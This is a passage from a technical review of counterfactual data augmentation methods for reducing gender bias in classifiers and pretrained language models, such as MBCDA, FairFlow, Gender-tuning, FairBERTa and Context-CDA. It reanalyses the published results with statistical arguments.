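Rewriting text for training a language model would cost much more. Qian and colleagues used the Perturber on a 160-gigabyte corpus to train their model FairBERTa. At roughly four bytes per token, that corpus has 40 billion tokens, and rewriting it at the same price would cost about $80,000. Speed was already a concern with their much smaller rewriter. T5 did slightly better on some measures but ran 16 times slower, so they chose BART.

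The objection is therefore weak for typical classifier datasets and much stronger for pretraining corpora. Developers can also run smaller open models on their own machines, as Parihar and colleagues did with Llama 3 to rephrase word-list swaps. Görge and colleagues had a model check at least 80,000 gender-swapped sentences, so a research group can prompt a model on that scale.

Some researchers still choose a word list for reasons other than cost. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) swaps gender in language models' responses with a fixed list and rules about neighbouring words. For example, "her" becomes "him" after "gave" or before "tomorrow", and "his" otherwise. The program leaves quotations, code and web addresses unchanged. The authors designed the swap, *τ*, so that applying it twice restores the original response *x*:

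$$\tau(\tau(x)) = x$$

A neural rewriter does not guarantee that a second pass will restore the original text. Once MBCDA has changed "Bachelor of Nursing" to "Master of Nursing", nothing in the new text shows which degree was right.

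## Experiments with classifiers trained on the rewritten text

The most direct way to compare rewriting methods is to train the same classifier on each method's output and measure how much its results differ between women and men. Tokpo and Calders did this with BERT classifiers for MBCDA in 2023 and for FairFlow in 2024. They reported the two rate gaps both times, and in 2024 they also reported accuracy.

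### Training data in which gender predicts the label

Each biography is labeled by whether the person's job is female-dominated or male-dominated, and Tokpo and Calders sampled the texts so that gender predicted the label. The 2023 sample has 8,286 women and 2,419 men in female-dominated jobs, and 1,936 women and 8,858 men in male-dominated ones. Guessing the label from gender alone would be right 80% of the time.

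They skewed the Jigsaw comments in the same way, so that most of the toxic ones mention women. In 2024 they added the human rights cases, where the classifier predicts whether the accused state is in Central or Eastern Europe. They left the training texts from these cases roughly balanced for comparison.

| Collection (2024 study) | Label to predict | Training texts | Women's share of the positive class in training | Test texts |
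|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Type of job | 18,000 | 12% | 4,000 |
| Jigsaw | Toxic or not | 5,000 | 77% | 1,000 |
| ECHR | Region of the accused state | 7,000 | 41% | 1,000 |

The 2024 test sets have equal numbers of texts for each label and for each gender. Gender therefore doesn't help predict the label in these sets, and a classifier that relies on it makes more mistakes.

### FairFlow's results

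| Augmentation | Biographies: TPR gap | FPR gap | Accuracy | Jigsaw: TPR gap | FPR gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.151 | 91.20% | 0.120 | 0.160 | 88.50% |
| Word list with names | 0.055 | 0.071 | 92.53% | 0.010 | 0.070 | 90.25% |
| Rewriter trained on unrepaired swaps | 0.051 | 0.074 | 92.64% | 0.025 | 0.060 | 90.62% |
| FairFlow version 1 (manual list) | 0.044 | 0.065 | 92.97% | 0.005 | 0.065 | 90.75% |
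| FairFlow version 2 (automatic list) | 0.057 | 0.070 | 92.81% | 0.040 | 0.080 | 90.00% |

Every method more than halves the true positive rate gap on the biographies and raises accuracy. The plain word list removes 59% of the gap, compared with 67% for version 1 and 57% for version 2.

On Jigsaw, version 2 leaves a gap four times as large as the word list does, which is consistent with its lower gender transfer accuracy on that dataset. Tokpo and Calders conclude that using the automatic list reduces bias only slightly less, which is true for the biographies but doubtful for the Jigsaw comments.

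Version 1, which uses the repair, gives a smaller true positive rate gap than the rewriter trained on unrepaired swaps, by 0.007 on the biographies and 0.020 on Jigsaw. However, its false positive rate gap on Jigsaw is slightly larger.

The court cases had almost no bias to remove, since the gaps in true and false positive rates were both zero before augmentation. Afterwards the true positive rate gap was 0.030 with the word list, zero with version 1 and 0.010 with the other two methods, while the false positive rate gap stayed at zero. Accuracy was between 97.36% and 98.32% for all five classifiers. The cases therefore can't show which method reduces bias best, but they suggest that augmentation does little harm to accuracy when gender was not already a useful clue.

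### MBCDA's results

In 2023, Tokpo and Calders trained classifiers on the same versions of the text that they had scored for fluency.

| Augmentation | Biographies: TPR gap | FPR gap | Jigsaw: TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.940 | 0.937 |
| Swaps supplied with the dataset | 0.052 | 0.054 | – | – |
| Word list without names | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.047 | 0.134 |
| Word list with names | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.021 | 0.126 |
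| MBCDA | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.161 |

MBCDA does slightly better than the word list with names on the biographies, but worse on Jigsaw, where its false positive rate gap is larger than even that of the list without names. Tokpo and Calders conclude that MBCDA mitigates bias better than dictionary-based approaches, but only the results on the biographies support this.

Adding names to the list lowers all four gaps. On the biographies, it lowers the true positive rate gap by 0.020, and replacing the list with MBCDA lowers it by another 0.002. The perplexity scores for the biographies show the same pattern.

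### How large a difference has to be

Tokpo and Calders give no margins of error for the gaps. The estimates here are calculations from the sizes of the 2024 test sets, not published figures. If a classifier's true positive rates for women and men are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the test set has *n*₁ women and *n*₂ men with the positive label, the standard error of the gap (its typical chance variation from one test sample to another) is

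$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

The 4,000 test biographies include about 1,000 for each combination of gender and label. With both rates near 0.9, the standard error of their difference is about 0.013. The 1,000 Jigsaw comments include 250 for each combination, so the standard error is about 0.027.

The Jigsaw test set was probably smaller than that. Apart from rounding, all five published accuracies are multiples of 0.125 percentage points and all the gaps are multiples of 0.005, as they would be with 800 comments. The standard error would then be 0.030. Version 1's advantage over the word list on the true positive rate gap, 0.005 against 0.010, would be a difference of one comment. A perfectly fair classifier would show an average gap of about 0.024 by chance, so scores of 0.005, 0.010 and 0.025 are all compatible with no bias of this kind.

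Comparing two classifiers on the same test texts reduces the noise. If the sample happens to include many hard biographies of women, both classifiers suffer, and only the texts on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on a share *d* of the texts in each group of *n*, the standard error of the difference between their gaps is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}}$$

The next table uses an assumed disagreement of 5% and 200 Jigsaw comments per group. A positive difference means the first method in the row left a smaller gap.

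| Difference in TPR gap | Biographies | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Word list, compared with no augmentation | 0.078 | 0.110 |
| Version 1, compared with word list | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Version 2, compared with word list | −0.002 | −0.030 |
| Standard error, ignoring the shared test texts | 0.019 | 0.042 |
| Standard error with 5% disagreement | 0.010 | 0.022 |

Augmentation clearly helps, with a benefit more than twice the larger standard error on Jigsaw and about four times on the biographies. The augmentation methods differ from each other by about one standard error or less. Version 2's poor result on Jigsaw is the closest to an exception.

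BERT classifiers also vary from one training run to the next, and sharing a test set does not remove this noise. The MBCDA ablations suggest how large it is. On Jigsaw, the true positive rate gap was 0.039 with the full system, 0.099 without the discriminator, 0.089 without the gender filter, and 0.047 without either. If each part really reduced the gap by 0.05 or 0.06, removing both should not leave the gap almost as small as it was with the full system. Most of this variation is probably chance, and it is about three times the difference between MBCDA and the word list.

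A better argument for the repair is that FairFlow version 1 beats the word list in eight of nine comparisons, covering the two gaps and accuracy on all three collections, and ties in the other. The comparisons are not independent, because three come from each classifier, but a consistent small advantage is more convincing than a single one. Repeating the whole experiment with perhaps ten random seeds would settle whether the advantage is real.

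### Why accuracy went up

Accuracy rose by 1.3 to 2.3 points in the FairFlow study, although methods for reducing bias often lower it somewhat. The rise is largely due to the balanced test sets, and Tokpo and Calders expected fairer classifiers to score better for this reason.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, work out how a gender cue changes a classifier's answers. They assume that a biography's job-related wording and its gender words are independent once the job is known. Let *p*\* be the probability of a female-dominated job judged from the wording alone, and let *p* be the probability that a well-trained classifier gives after also seeing gender *s*. Their result, written in odds, is

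$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p^*}{1-p^*} \times \frac{P(s \mid \text{female-dominated job})}{P(s \mid \text{male-dominated job})}$$

In the 2023 training sample, women make up 77.4% of the people in female-dominated jobs and 17.9% of those in male-dominated ones. The word "she" therefore multiplies the odds that a person's job is female-dominated by 4.3, and "he" divides them by 3.6.

Suppose the wording of a man's biography makes a female-dominated job 70% likely. The odds are 7 to 3, and after division by 3.6 they correspond to a probability of 39%. The classifier will answer "male-dominated", whereas one that ignored gender would answer "female-dominated". Which of them is right more often depends on the test data:

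| Correct answers for 100 such men | Classifier that uses gender | Classifier that ignores gender |
|---|---|---|
| Test set with gender balanced across jobs | 30 | 70 |
| Test set with the same skew as the training data | 61 | 39 |

Dropping the gender cue makes the classifier more accurate on a balanced test set but less accurate on skewed data, where the cue is informative. Most real collections of biographies are skewed, including the full Bias in Bios. The FairFlow results therefore do not show that a classifier would keep its accuracy on the population it would be used on.

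How much accuracy the classifier would lose depends on how many biographies leave the job ambiguous. If nearly all of them make the job obvious, gender rarely changes the answer and the loss is small. Accuracy hardly changed in the deletion experiment by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which suggests that this is the case.

A balanced test is still a reasonable way to find out whether a classifier bases its predictions on people's work. A developer who needs to know how much accuracy will be lost by making the classifier fairer also needs to report accuracy on an unaltered sample.

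### Figures that don't fit

The unaugmented Jigsaw classifier has a true positive rate gap of 0.940 in the 2023 study and 0.120 in the 2024 one. A gap of 0.940 means that the classifier flagged at least 94% of the toxic comments about one gender and at most 6% of those about the other. Its false positive rate gap was 0.937, so it treated harmless comments almost the same way. It was detecting gender rather than toxicity, and would have been right only about half the time on a balanced test set.

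A misprint is unlikely, because both gaps are that large and two of the ablations also have gaps above 0.8. The sample sizes suggest another explanation. Tokpo and Calders list 2,595 toxic and 1,000 harmless comments about women, and 1,000 toxic and 3,000 harmless comments about men. These add up to 7,595, but Tokpo and Calders give the size of the dataset as 5,595, which is the sum of the toxic comments about women and the harmless comments about men. If the classifier trained only on those two groups, gender predicted the label perfectly, and the classifier could fit the training data without learning anything else.

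If that is what happened, the 2023 Jigsaw experiment started from a far more extreme bias than the 2024 one, so the sizes of the two reductions cannot be compared. The 2023 experiment would still show that augmentation has a strong effect, since adding swapped copies cut the true positive rate gap from 0.940 to between 0.021 and 0.047.

The F1 scores in the FairFlow study are also puzzling, because they range from 47.9 to 53.2 while the accuracies range from 88% to 98%. On a test set with equal classes, a classifier with 91.2% accuracy must have an F1 between about 90 and 92, however its errors are split between the classes. The published scores therefore cannot be ordinary F1 scores for those test sets. They are not halved F1 scores either, because doubling the court-case scores would give more than 100. The accuracies are plausible, but the F1 scores are best ignored.

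### Gender-tuning: masking during training

MBCDA and FairFlow rewrite the texts before training begins, whereas *Gender-tuning* (Ghanbarzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses a masked language model to change gendered words while the classifier is learning. In each batch of training texts, a program masks the gendered words that appear on a list, the model fills the blanks, and the classifier is trained to predict the original label from the altered text. The replacements can differ on each pass through the data. For example, the model filled the blanks in "he is at 22 a powerful actor" with "boy" and "actor" on the second pass and "she" and "actress" on the third.

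Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{perturb}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

The perturbation loss is small when the model gives the hidden word a high probability, and the task loss is small when the classifier gives the right label. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues tried values of *α* from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.7. This puts most of the weight on the perturbation loss, which trains the model to restore the original word, including its gender.

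Their check of 300 altered texts confirms how often mask filling fails to swap gender:

| What the model put in the blanks | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| Neutral words, such as "people" for "men" | 46% |
| The same words as before | 29% |
| Words of the other gender | 17% |
| Other words of the same gender | 7% |
| An unknown-word marker | 1% |

Gender-tuning turned only about one text in six into a counterfactual. It mostly makes texts neutral or leaves their gender unchanged, so it is closer to deleting gender cues at random than to CDA.

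Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues argue that the combined loss prevents the unchanged texts from teaching the classifier a bias. When the classifier gets such a text wrong, the loss remains high and training continues. They report that this happened with 60% of the unchanged texts. But a wrong label does not necessarily indicate gender bias, and ordinary training also continues when the classifier makes mistakes.

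They tested the method with BERT and RoBERTa on three standard tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA), and deciding whether a passage answers a question (QNLI). They measured bias with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), a version of WEAT that puts words and names into simple sentences such as "This is a [word]". The table gives the average absolute effect size over six SEAT tests, where zero means no bias. As a control, they masked 5% of all words at random instead of the gendered ones.

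| Model and task | Bias: ordinary training | Random masking | Gender-tuning | Task score: ordinary training | Random masking | Gender-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.291 | 0.331 | 0.176 | 91.97 | 92.66 | 92.10 |
| BERT, CoLA | 0.181 | 0.343 | 0.096 | 56.51 | 56.85 | 56.60 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.365 | 0.178 | 0.091 | 91.30 | 91.61 | 91.32 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.630 | 0.605 | 0.461 | 93.57 | 93.92 | 93.69 |
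| RoBERTa, CoLA | 0.210 | 0.201 | 0.166 | 57.35 | 57.55 | 58.54 |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.230 | 92.03 | 92.51 | 92.09 |

Gender-tuning lowers average bias by between 21% and 75% and never lowers the task score. But random masking has the better task score in five of the six rows, so the small gains in task score probably come from extra practice at predicting words and have nothing to do with gender. The paper labels the CoLA scores as accuracy, but they are probably Matthews correlations, the usual measure for that task.

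For BERT on SST-2, nearly all of the average improvement comes from one test, which measures how men's and women's names are associated with maths and art. Its effect size fell from 1.15 to 0.31, while the average of the other five tests rose slightly, from 0.11 to 0.15.

SEAT measures intrinsic bias, meaning associations inside a model. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues showed that masking gendered words during training can weaken these associations without hurting the model's task performance. They did not compare the classifiers' errors for women and men, so their experiment does not show whether the classifiers made fairer decisions. It also does not show how their method compares with word-list swapping, because the methods they tested it against edit sentence vectors instead of swapping words.

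### Text decoded from edited vectors

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, use no word list at all. They turn a biography *s* into a vector, change the gender in the vector, and then convert it back into text:

$$s' = \text{decode}(f(\text{encode}(s)))$$

The encoder, GTR-base, averages its word vectors into one vector for the whole biography. The decoder uses a technique that John Morris and colleagues published in 2023. It drafts a text, encodes the draft, compares the result with the target vector, and revises the draft, up to 20 times in these experiments.

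Avitan and colleagues tried three versions of the edit *f*:

- **LEACE** erases gender, so that no linear classifier can recover it from the vectors.
- **MiMiC** transforms the vectors of one gender so that they have the same average and the same spread as those of the other.
- **MiMiC+** applies MiMiC and then pushes the vectors further towards the other gender.

They added the resulting texts to the original biographies and trained a simple classifier on top of RoBERTa to choose among all 28 occupations. They measured bias as the root mean square of the true positive rate gaps, in percentage points.

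| Training data | Accuracy | F1 | RMS TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.42% | 79.63 | 14.27 |
| Biographies decoded without any edit | 81.52% | 72.08 | 13.69 |
| Biographies without gender words | 85.33% | 77.75 | 11.22 |
| Originals plus LEACE texts | 86.59% | 81.80 | 12.95 |
| Originals plus MiMiC texts | 86.12% | 80.92 | 12.13 |
| Originals plus MiMiC+ texts | 85.76% | 80.31 | 10.59 |

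Augmentation lowers the gap by 9% to 26%. These percentages cannot be compared with the 59% that the word list achieved in the FairFlow study, because that study had two labels and exaggerated the bias. Avitan and colleagues write that augmentation reduces bias more than omitting overt gender markers does, but in their results this is true only for MiMiC+.

These figures also give some idea of how accuracy changes when the data keep their natural gender imbalance. Accuracy falls by 0.3 points with MiMiC and 0.7 with MiMiC+, the two edits that reduce the gap most, and rises by 0.2 with LEACE. The loss in accuracy is small, but the large gain seen in the balanced tests is gone.

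F1 rises with all three edits, but this may be only because the extra texts give the classifier more varied examples of rare occupations. Training a classifier on the originals plus the biographies decoded without an edit would have tested this, but the experiment only includes one trained on the decoded texts alone. There is also no comparison with word-list swapping.

The texts are poor counterfactuals. Decoding alone lowers the classifier's accuracy by nearly 5 points because it destroys information about people's work. After the MiMiC edit, human annotators read 82% of the women's biographies as being about men and 86% of the men's as being about women. But in one example, the edit that changed a law graduate's gender also swapped the universities that had awarded the two degrees.

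The edits also add stereotypes. When MiMiC+ changed a Florida lawyer into a woman, the new text said she practiced family law, which the original did not mention. Changing doctors from men to women often replaced "Dr." with "Ms", and changing women to men made the word "developer" more common. The researchers observed this effect here, whereas it is only a possibility when BART repairs a word-list swap.

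Surprisingly, MiMiC+ has the smallest gap, even though Avitan and colleagues found that its texts overuse stereotypical markers. This may be because stereotyped copies make the classifier rely less on cues that a word swap leaves in place, such as the topics typical of women's biographies. A copy labelled "attorney" that contains both "she" and such topics teaches the classifier that such a text can describe an attorney. If so, copies unsuitable for training a text generator might still be useful for training a classifier.

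A classifier that takes vectors as input does not need the text. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) added edited vectors to the training data for Bias in Bios. The average true positive rate gap, weighted by occupation, fell from 0.070 to 0.060 without a loss of accuracy. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its gender imbalance fell from 0.81 to 0.69. Erasing gender from the vectors gave similar results.

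### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have replaced BART with larger language models, but they have not shown a clear advantage over word lists in classifiers' decisions.

Parihar and colleagues debiased BERT and GPT-2 on news text that Llama 3 had rephrased after a word-list swap. They then trained both models on Bias in Bios, without rewriting the biographies. The true positive rate gap and the results of a bias test based on logical inference were about the same as after debiasing with ordinary swaps. On a third test, which compares similarity scores for sentence pairs before and after a gender swap, the rephrased text worked better than ordinary swaps for BERT but not for GPT-2.

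In the small experiment in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, the classifier trained with GPT-4's rewrites had the highest accuracy, 99.1%, compared with 95.6% for simple swaps and 96.7% without augmentation. The task was to detect whether a sentence mentions cash, which has little to do with gender. The researchers also appear to have split each dataset into training and test sentences after augmenting it. The published accuracies imply that about 74% of the test sentences were about men in the unaugmented experiment and 47% in the one with GPT-4, so the classifiers were not tested on the same sentences. Some test sentences may have been rewrites of training sentences, which would inflate the accuracy.

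Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, made a more useful comparison, although it covers nationality, religion and other attributes as well as gender. They started from 2,649 Dutch posts that contained one of 85 words for social groups and created counterfactuals in four ways:

- **Dictionary substitution** replaced a group word with another of the same category and grammatical type, which gave 20,393 new posts.
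- **Likelihood filtering** tried every other word on the list and kept a new post if GPT-2 found it at least as probable as the original, which gave 49,104.
- **Prompting with the list** asked a language model to make the replacement from the 85 words, which gave 21,562.
- **Open prompting** let the language model choose the replacement itself, which gave 15,175.

The language model produced more correct Dutch, but training on its posts did not make the classifier fairer, particularly for hateful posts. The two simpler methods did improve fairness, even though likelihood filtering often introduced grammatical errors, such as an adjective where Dutch requires a noun. This supports the earlier argument that errors that look absurd to a reader may do little harm to a classifier.

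Accuracy was 75% without augmentation and between 77% and 79% with it. The methods had similar F1 scores on each of the four labels, and the plain average of those scores is about 0.61 to 0.63 for every method. The reported overall F1 scores differ more, at 0.61 for the language model and 0.79 for the simpler methods, apparently because Bauer and colleagues gave the plain average for the language model's two versions and an average weighted by class size for the others.

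Matton and colleagues leave the training data unchanged and instead use a language model's rewrites at prediction time. For each new text, their method creates a version for each gender, runs the classifier on each version and averages the predictions. For the man whose wording makes a female-dominated job 70% likely, a classifier with the 2023 skew would give 39% for the version with "he" and 91% for the version with "she". The average is 65%, so the prediction changes to "female-dominated".

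Under their assumptions, this simple average ranks texts as well as the best possible classifier that ignores gender, though its probabilities are slightly off. Across six language models and two classification tasks, a refined version that sometimes uses unequal weights often came close to models trained on balanced data. It needs no retraining or access to a model's parameters, but it requires rewriting every text to be classified.

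## Experiments with word vectors and language models trained on rewritten corpora

Augmenting a classifier's training data reduces bias in that one classifier. Word vectors and pretrained language models go into many systems, so rewriting the text they learn from might reduce bias in all those systems. Researchers have tried this with corpora ranging from a few thousand sentences to 160 gigabytes. Bias inside the models usually falls, but the decisions of classifiers built on them are hardly any fairer.

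### WEAT and word vectors from MBCDA's text

Tokpo and Calders trained word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector, on the output of MBCDA and of the word lists. They then applied the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares four sets of words. For the biographies, *X* contains 11 jobs stereotyped as women's, such as "nurse" and "secretary", and *Y* contains 9 stereotyped as men's, such as "engineer" and "pilot". *A* contains words for women, such as "she" and "mother", and *B* contains words for men. The association of a word *w* with women is

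$$s(w) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

Cosine similarity, written cos, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The WEAT score is the sum of the associations in *X* minus the sum in *Y*:

$$\text{WEAT} = \sum_{x \in X} s(x) - \sum_{y \in Y} s(y)$$

The effect size *d*, which Hall Maudslay and colleagues used for their news vectors, compares averages instead of sums and divides by the standard deviation of *s* over all the words in *X* and *Y*:

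$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}$$

If the women's jobs average 0.04, the men's jobs average −0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.05, *d* is 1.2. For the biographies, the effect size is safer than the WEAT score because *X* has two more words than *Y*, so the WEAT score would be above zero even if all 20 jobs leaned towards women by the same small amount.

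For the Jigsaw comments, the target words are 25 pleasant words, such as "rainbow", and 25 unpleasant ones, such as "poison". The table gives *d* for vectors with 50, 100 and 300 dimensions.

| Training text | Biographies: 50 | 100 | 300 | Jigsaw: 50 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.173 | 0.309 | 0.286 | 0.205 | 0.352 | 0.386 |
| Swaps supplied with the dataset | 0.176 | 0.121 | 0.128 | – | – | – |
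| Word list without names | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.141 | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.089 |
| Word list with names | 0.059 | 0.084 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| MBCDA | −0.095 | −0.108 | −0.080 | −0.001 | −0.015 | 0.007 |

A score of zero means no bias, and a negative score means bias in the other direction. Tokpo and Calders instead count lower scores as better and conclude that MBCDA improves on the word lists. MBCDA's scores are closest to zero on the Jigsaw comments at all three sizes, but the word list with names is closest on the biographies at all three.

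None of these differences is reliable. With 11 and 9 words drawn at random from words with no gender stereotype, *d* would typically differ from zero by about 0.45 by chance, and with two sets of 25 words, by about 0.28. Even the untreated vectors therefore show no clear bias on this test, which leaves little for any method to remove. Hall Maudslay and colleagues' comparison of word lists on news text is more informative because they started from a *d* of 1.32, on a different WEAT test.

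The Jigsaw results also depend on the measure. At size 100, the word list without names lowers the effect size *d* from 0.352 to 0.102 but raises the WEAT score from 0.047 to 0.081. The effect size fell only because the associations of individual words became more spread out. This may have little to do with gender, since the collection is small and doubling it gives word2vec more text to learn from.

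The ablations don't show whether repairing the swaps helps. For the biographies, the unrepaired and unfiltered versions have identical scores at all three vector sizes, apparently because of the copying error noted earlier. On Jigsaw at size 100, *d* is −0.015 for the full system and 0.141 for unrepaired swaps with the discriminator, but the latter system had failed to change the gender of about half the texts.

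### FairBERTa: pretraining on the Perturber's output

Qian and colleagues pretrained FairBERTa, a language model with the same design as the base version of RoBERTa, on the Perturber's output. They trained one FairBERTa model on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia and another on RoBERTa's full 160-gigabyte training corpus.

A program divided the corpus into chunks of 256 tokens, and the Perturber's version of each chunk replaced the original. The corpus stayed the same size, as it does with counterfactual data substitution (CDS). CDS leaves about half of the texts unchanged, whereas this procedure sends every chunk containing a listed word to the Perturber, which sometimes changes a person's age or race instead of gender.

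One of the tests was CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, quote a pair in which one sentence says that washing the dishes was "his wife's duty" and the other that it was "her husband's duty". A masked language model doesn't directly give the probability of a whole sentence, so the test hides each word in turn and adds up the log-probabilities:

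$$\text{PLL}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid s \text{ without } w_i)$$

The CrowS-Pairs score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence gets the higher total, so 50 means no overall preference. A second test, HolisticBias, puts descriptions of people into sentence templates. It reports the percentage of description pairs for which the model's likelihoods differ significantly, and lower is better.

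| Gender bias test | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |

All four comparisons favour FairBERTa, but by very different amounts. The HolisticBias score fell by 45% with the small corpus and by 12% with the large one. The CrowS-Pairs scores are consistent with a test set of 262 gender pairs. If that is its size, the improvement from 52.3 to 51.9 comes from one pair of sentences, and the improvement from 55.0 to 51.5 comes from nine. The share of statistically significant results on WEAT and its sentence version, SEAT, which cover race as well as gender, fell from 53.5% to 40.0% with the small corpus and from 60.0% to 36.7% with the large one.

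FairBERTa lost no general ability as measured by six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. It averaged 83.32 against RoBERTa's 83.26 with the small corpus, and 84.65 against 84.29 with the large one. Each task's score is the median of five fine-tuning runs, but each comparison involves only one pretrained model of each kind. The 160-gigabyte RoBERTa is the publicly released model, not one that Qian and colleagues trained alongside FairBERTa, so some of the difference may come from other details of training.

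The experiment includes no model pretrained on word-list swaps, so it shows that rewriting a corpus can reduce measured bias, but not that the Perturber does this better than a list would. That comparison matters because running the Perturber on 160 gigabytes of text takes much more compute than swapping words from a list.

### Fine-tuning on rewritten task data

Qian and colleagues also used the Perturber on the training data for the GLUE tasks, replacing each example with its rewritten version and keeping the label. To test the result, they rewrote the test examples too and counted how often the classifier *f* changed its answer:

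$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\lvert\{x : f(x) \neq f(\tilde{x})\}\rvert}{\lvert\{x\}\rvert}$$

Here *x̃* is the Perturber's version of *x*, and the count includes only examples that mention someone's gender, race or age. The flip rates in the table are averages over five tasks, and the GLUE scores are averages over six.

| Model | Task data | Flips, 16 GB | Flips, 160 GB | GLUE, 16 GB | GLUE, 160 GB |
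|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Original | 4.75% | 4.66% | 83.26 | 84.29 |
| RoBERTa | Rewritten | 4.08% | 3.23% | 82.37 | 83.91 |
| FairBERTa | Original | 4.25% | 3.57% | 83.32 | 84.65 |
| FairBERTa | Rewritten | 3.39% | 3.19% | 82.38 | 84.09 |

Rewriting the task data lowered the flip rate for all four models, by 0.4 to 1.4 points, and the GLUE average by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Qian and colleagues reasonably describe the GLUE decline as no serious loss of performance, though scores fell by as much as 2.7 points on RTE, a small task that involves judging whether one sentence implies another.

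For RoBERTa, rewriting the task data reduced flips more than rewriting the whole pretraining corpus did. With the large corpus, the flip rate fell from 4.66% to 3.23% with rewritten task data and to 3.57% with rewritten pretraining data. Doing both gave 3.19%, hardly better than rewriting the task data alone. Task data are also much smaller than a pretraining corpus, so starting with them takes less work.

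The individual results behind the averages are somewhat noisy. On the sentiment task, all the flip rates are multiples of 0.51%, as they would be with 196 test texts, so a fall from 1.02% to 0.51% may reflect a change in only one text. On RTE, the rate never fell, and it doubled from 3.23% to 6.45% for the larger FairBERTa.

A more basic problem is that the Perturber produced both the training data and the test data. If it tends to choose certain names or leave certain words alone, the classifier learns to ignore the same changes the test uses. A test set made by hand or with a word list would have been a better check. The measure also does not show whether a classifier makes more mistakes about real women than about real men.

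### Context-CDA and semantic entropy

Context-CDA uses Llama 3 8B to rephrase text produced by word-list swapping. It is meant to reduce a model's bias without making the model worse at ordinary language. The last step before training removes the 30% of rephrased texts for which the target model's uncertainty is highest.

The measure of uncertainty is semantic entropy. A language model may spread its probability over many sentences just because there are many ways to say the same thing. Semantic entropy ignores differences in wording and asks how far the probability is spread over different meanings. Let *C*ⱼ be the group of rephrasings with the same meaning as rephrasing *j*, out of *n* in total, and let *p* be the probability of the whole group. For a counterfactual *x*,

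$$\text{SE}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(C_j \mid x)$$

Suppose there are ten rephrasings. If all ten mean the same thing, they form one group with probability 1, and the entropy is 0. If nine share one meaning and the tenth has another, the groups have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33. If they split into two groups of five, each group has probability 0.5, and the entropy is 0.69. The filter would drop the third case first.

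Parihar and colleagues compared thresholds of 20%, 30% and 40% and chose 30%. They made this choice using the same bias benchmarks as in their main results, which may make Context-CDA look slightly better than it is. They didn't test the pipeline without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

### What the StereoSet scores reveal about Context-CDA

The main benchmark was StereoSet, which has 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion according to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025). A typical item is a sentence with a gap and three possible words. For "Girls tend to be more [blank] than boys", the stereotyped word is "soft", the opposite is "determined" and the meaningless one is "fish". The benchmark gives three scores:

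- **The stereotype score (SS)** is the percentage of items for which the model prefers the stereotyped word to its opposite. The ideal is 50.
- **The language modelling score (LMS)** is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful word to the meaningless one. The ideal is 100.
- **The combined score (ICAT)** rewards a model for doing well on both:

$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

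After Context-CDA, BERT has an SS of 57.75 and an LMS of 78.67, so its combined score is 78.67 × (100 − 57.75) / 50 = 66.48.

| Model | Treatment | SS | LMS | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
| | Plain CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| | Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2 | None | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
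| | Plain CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
| | Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

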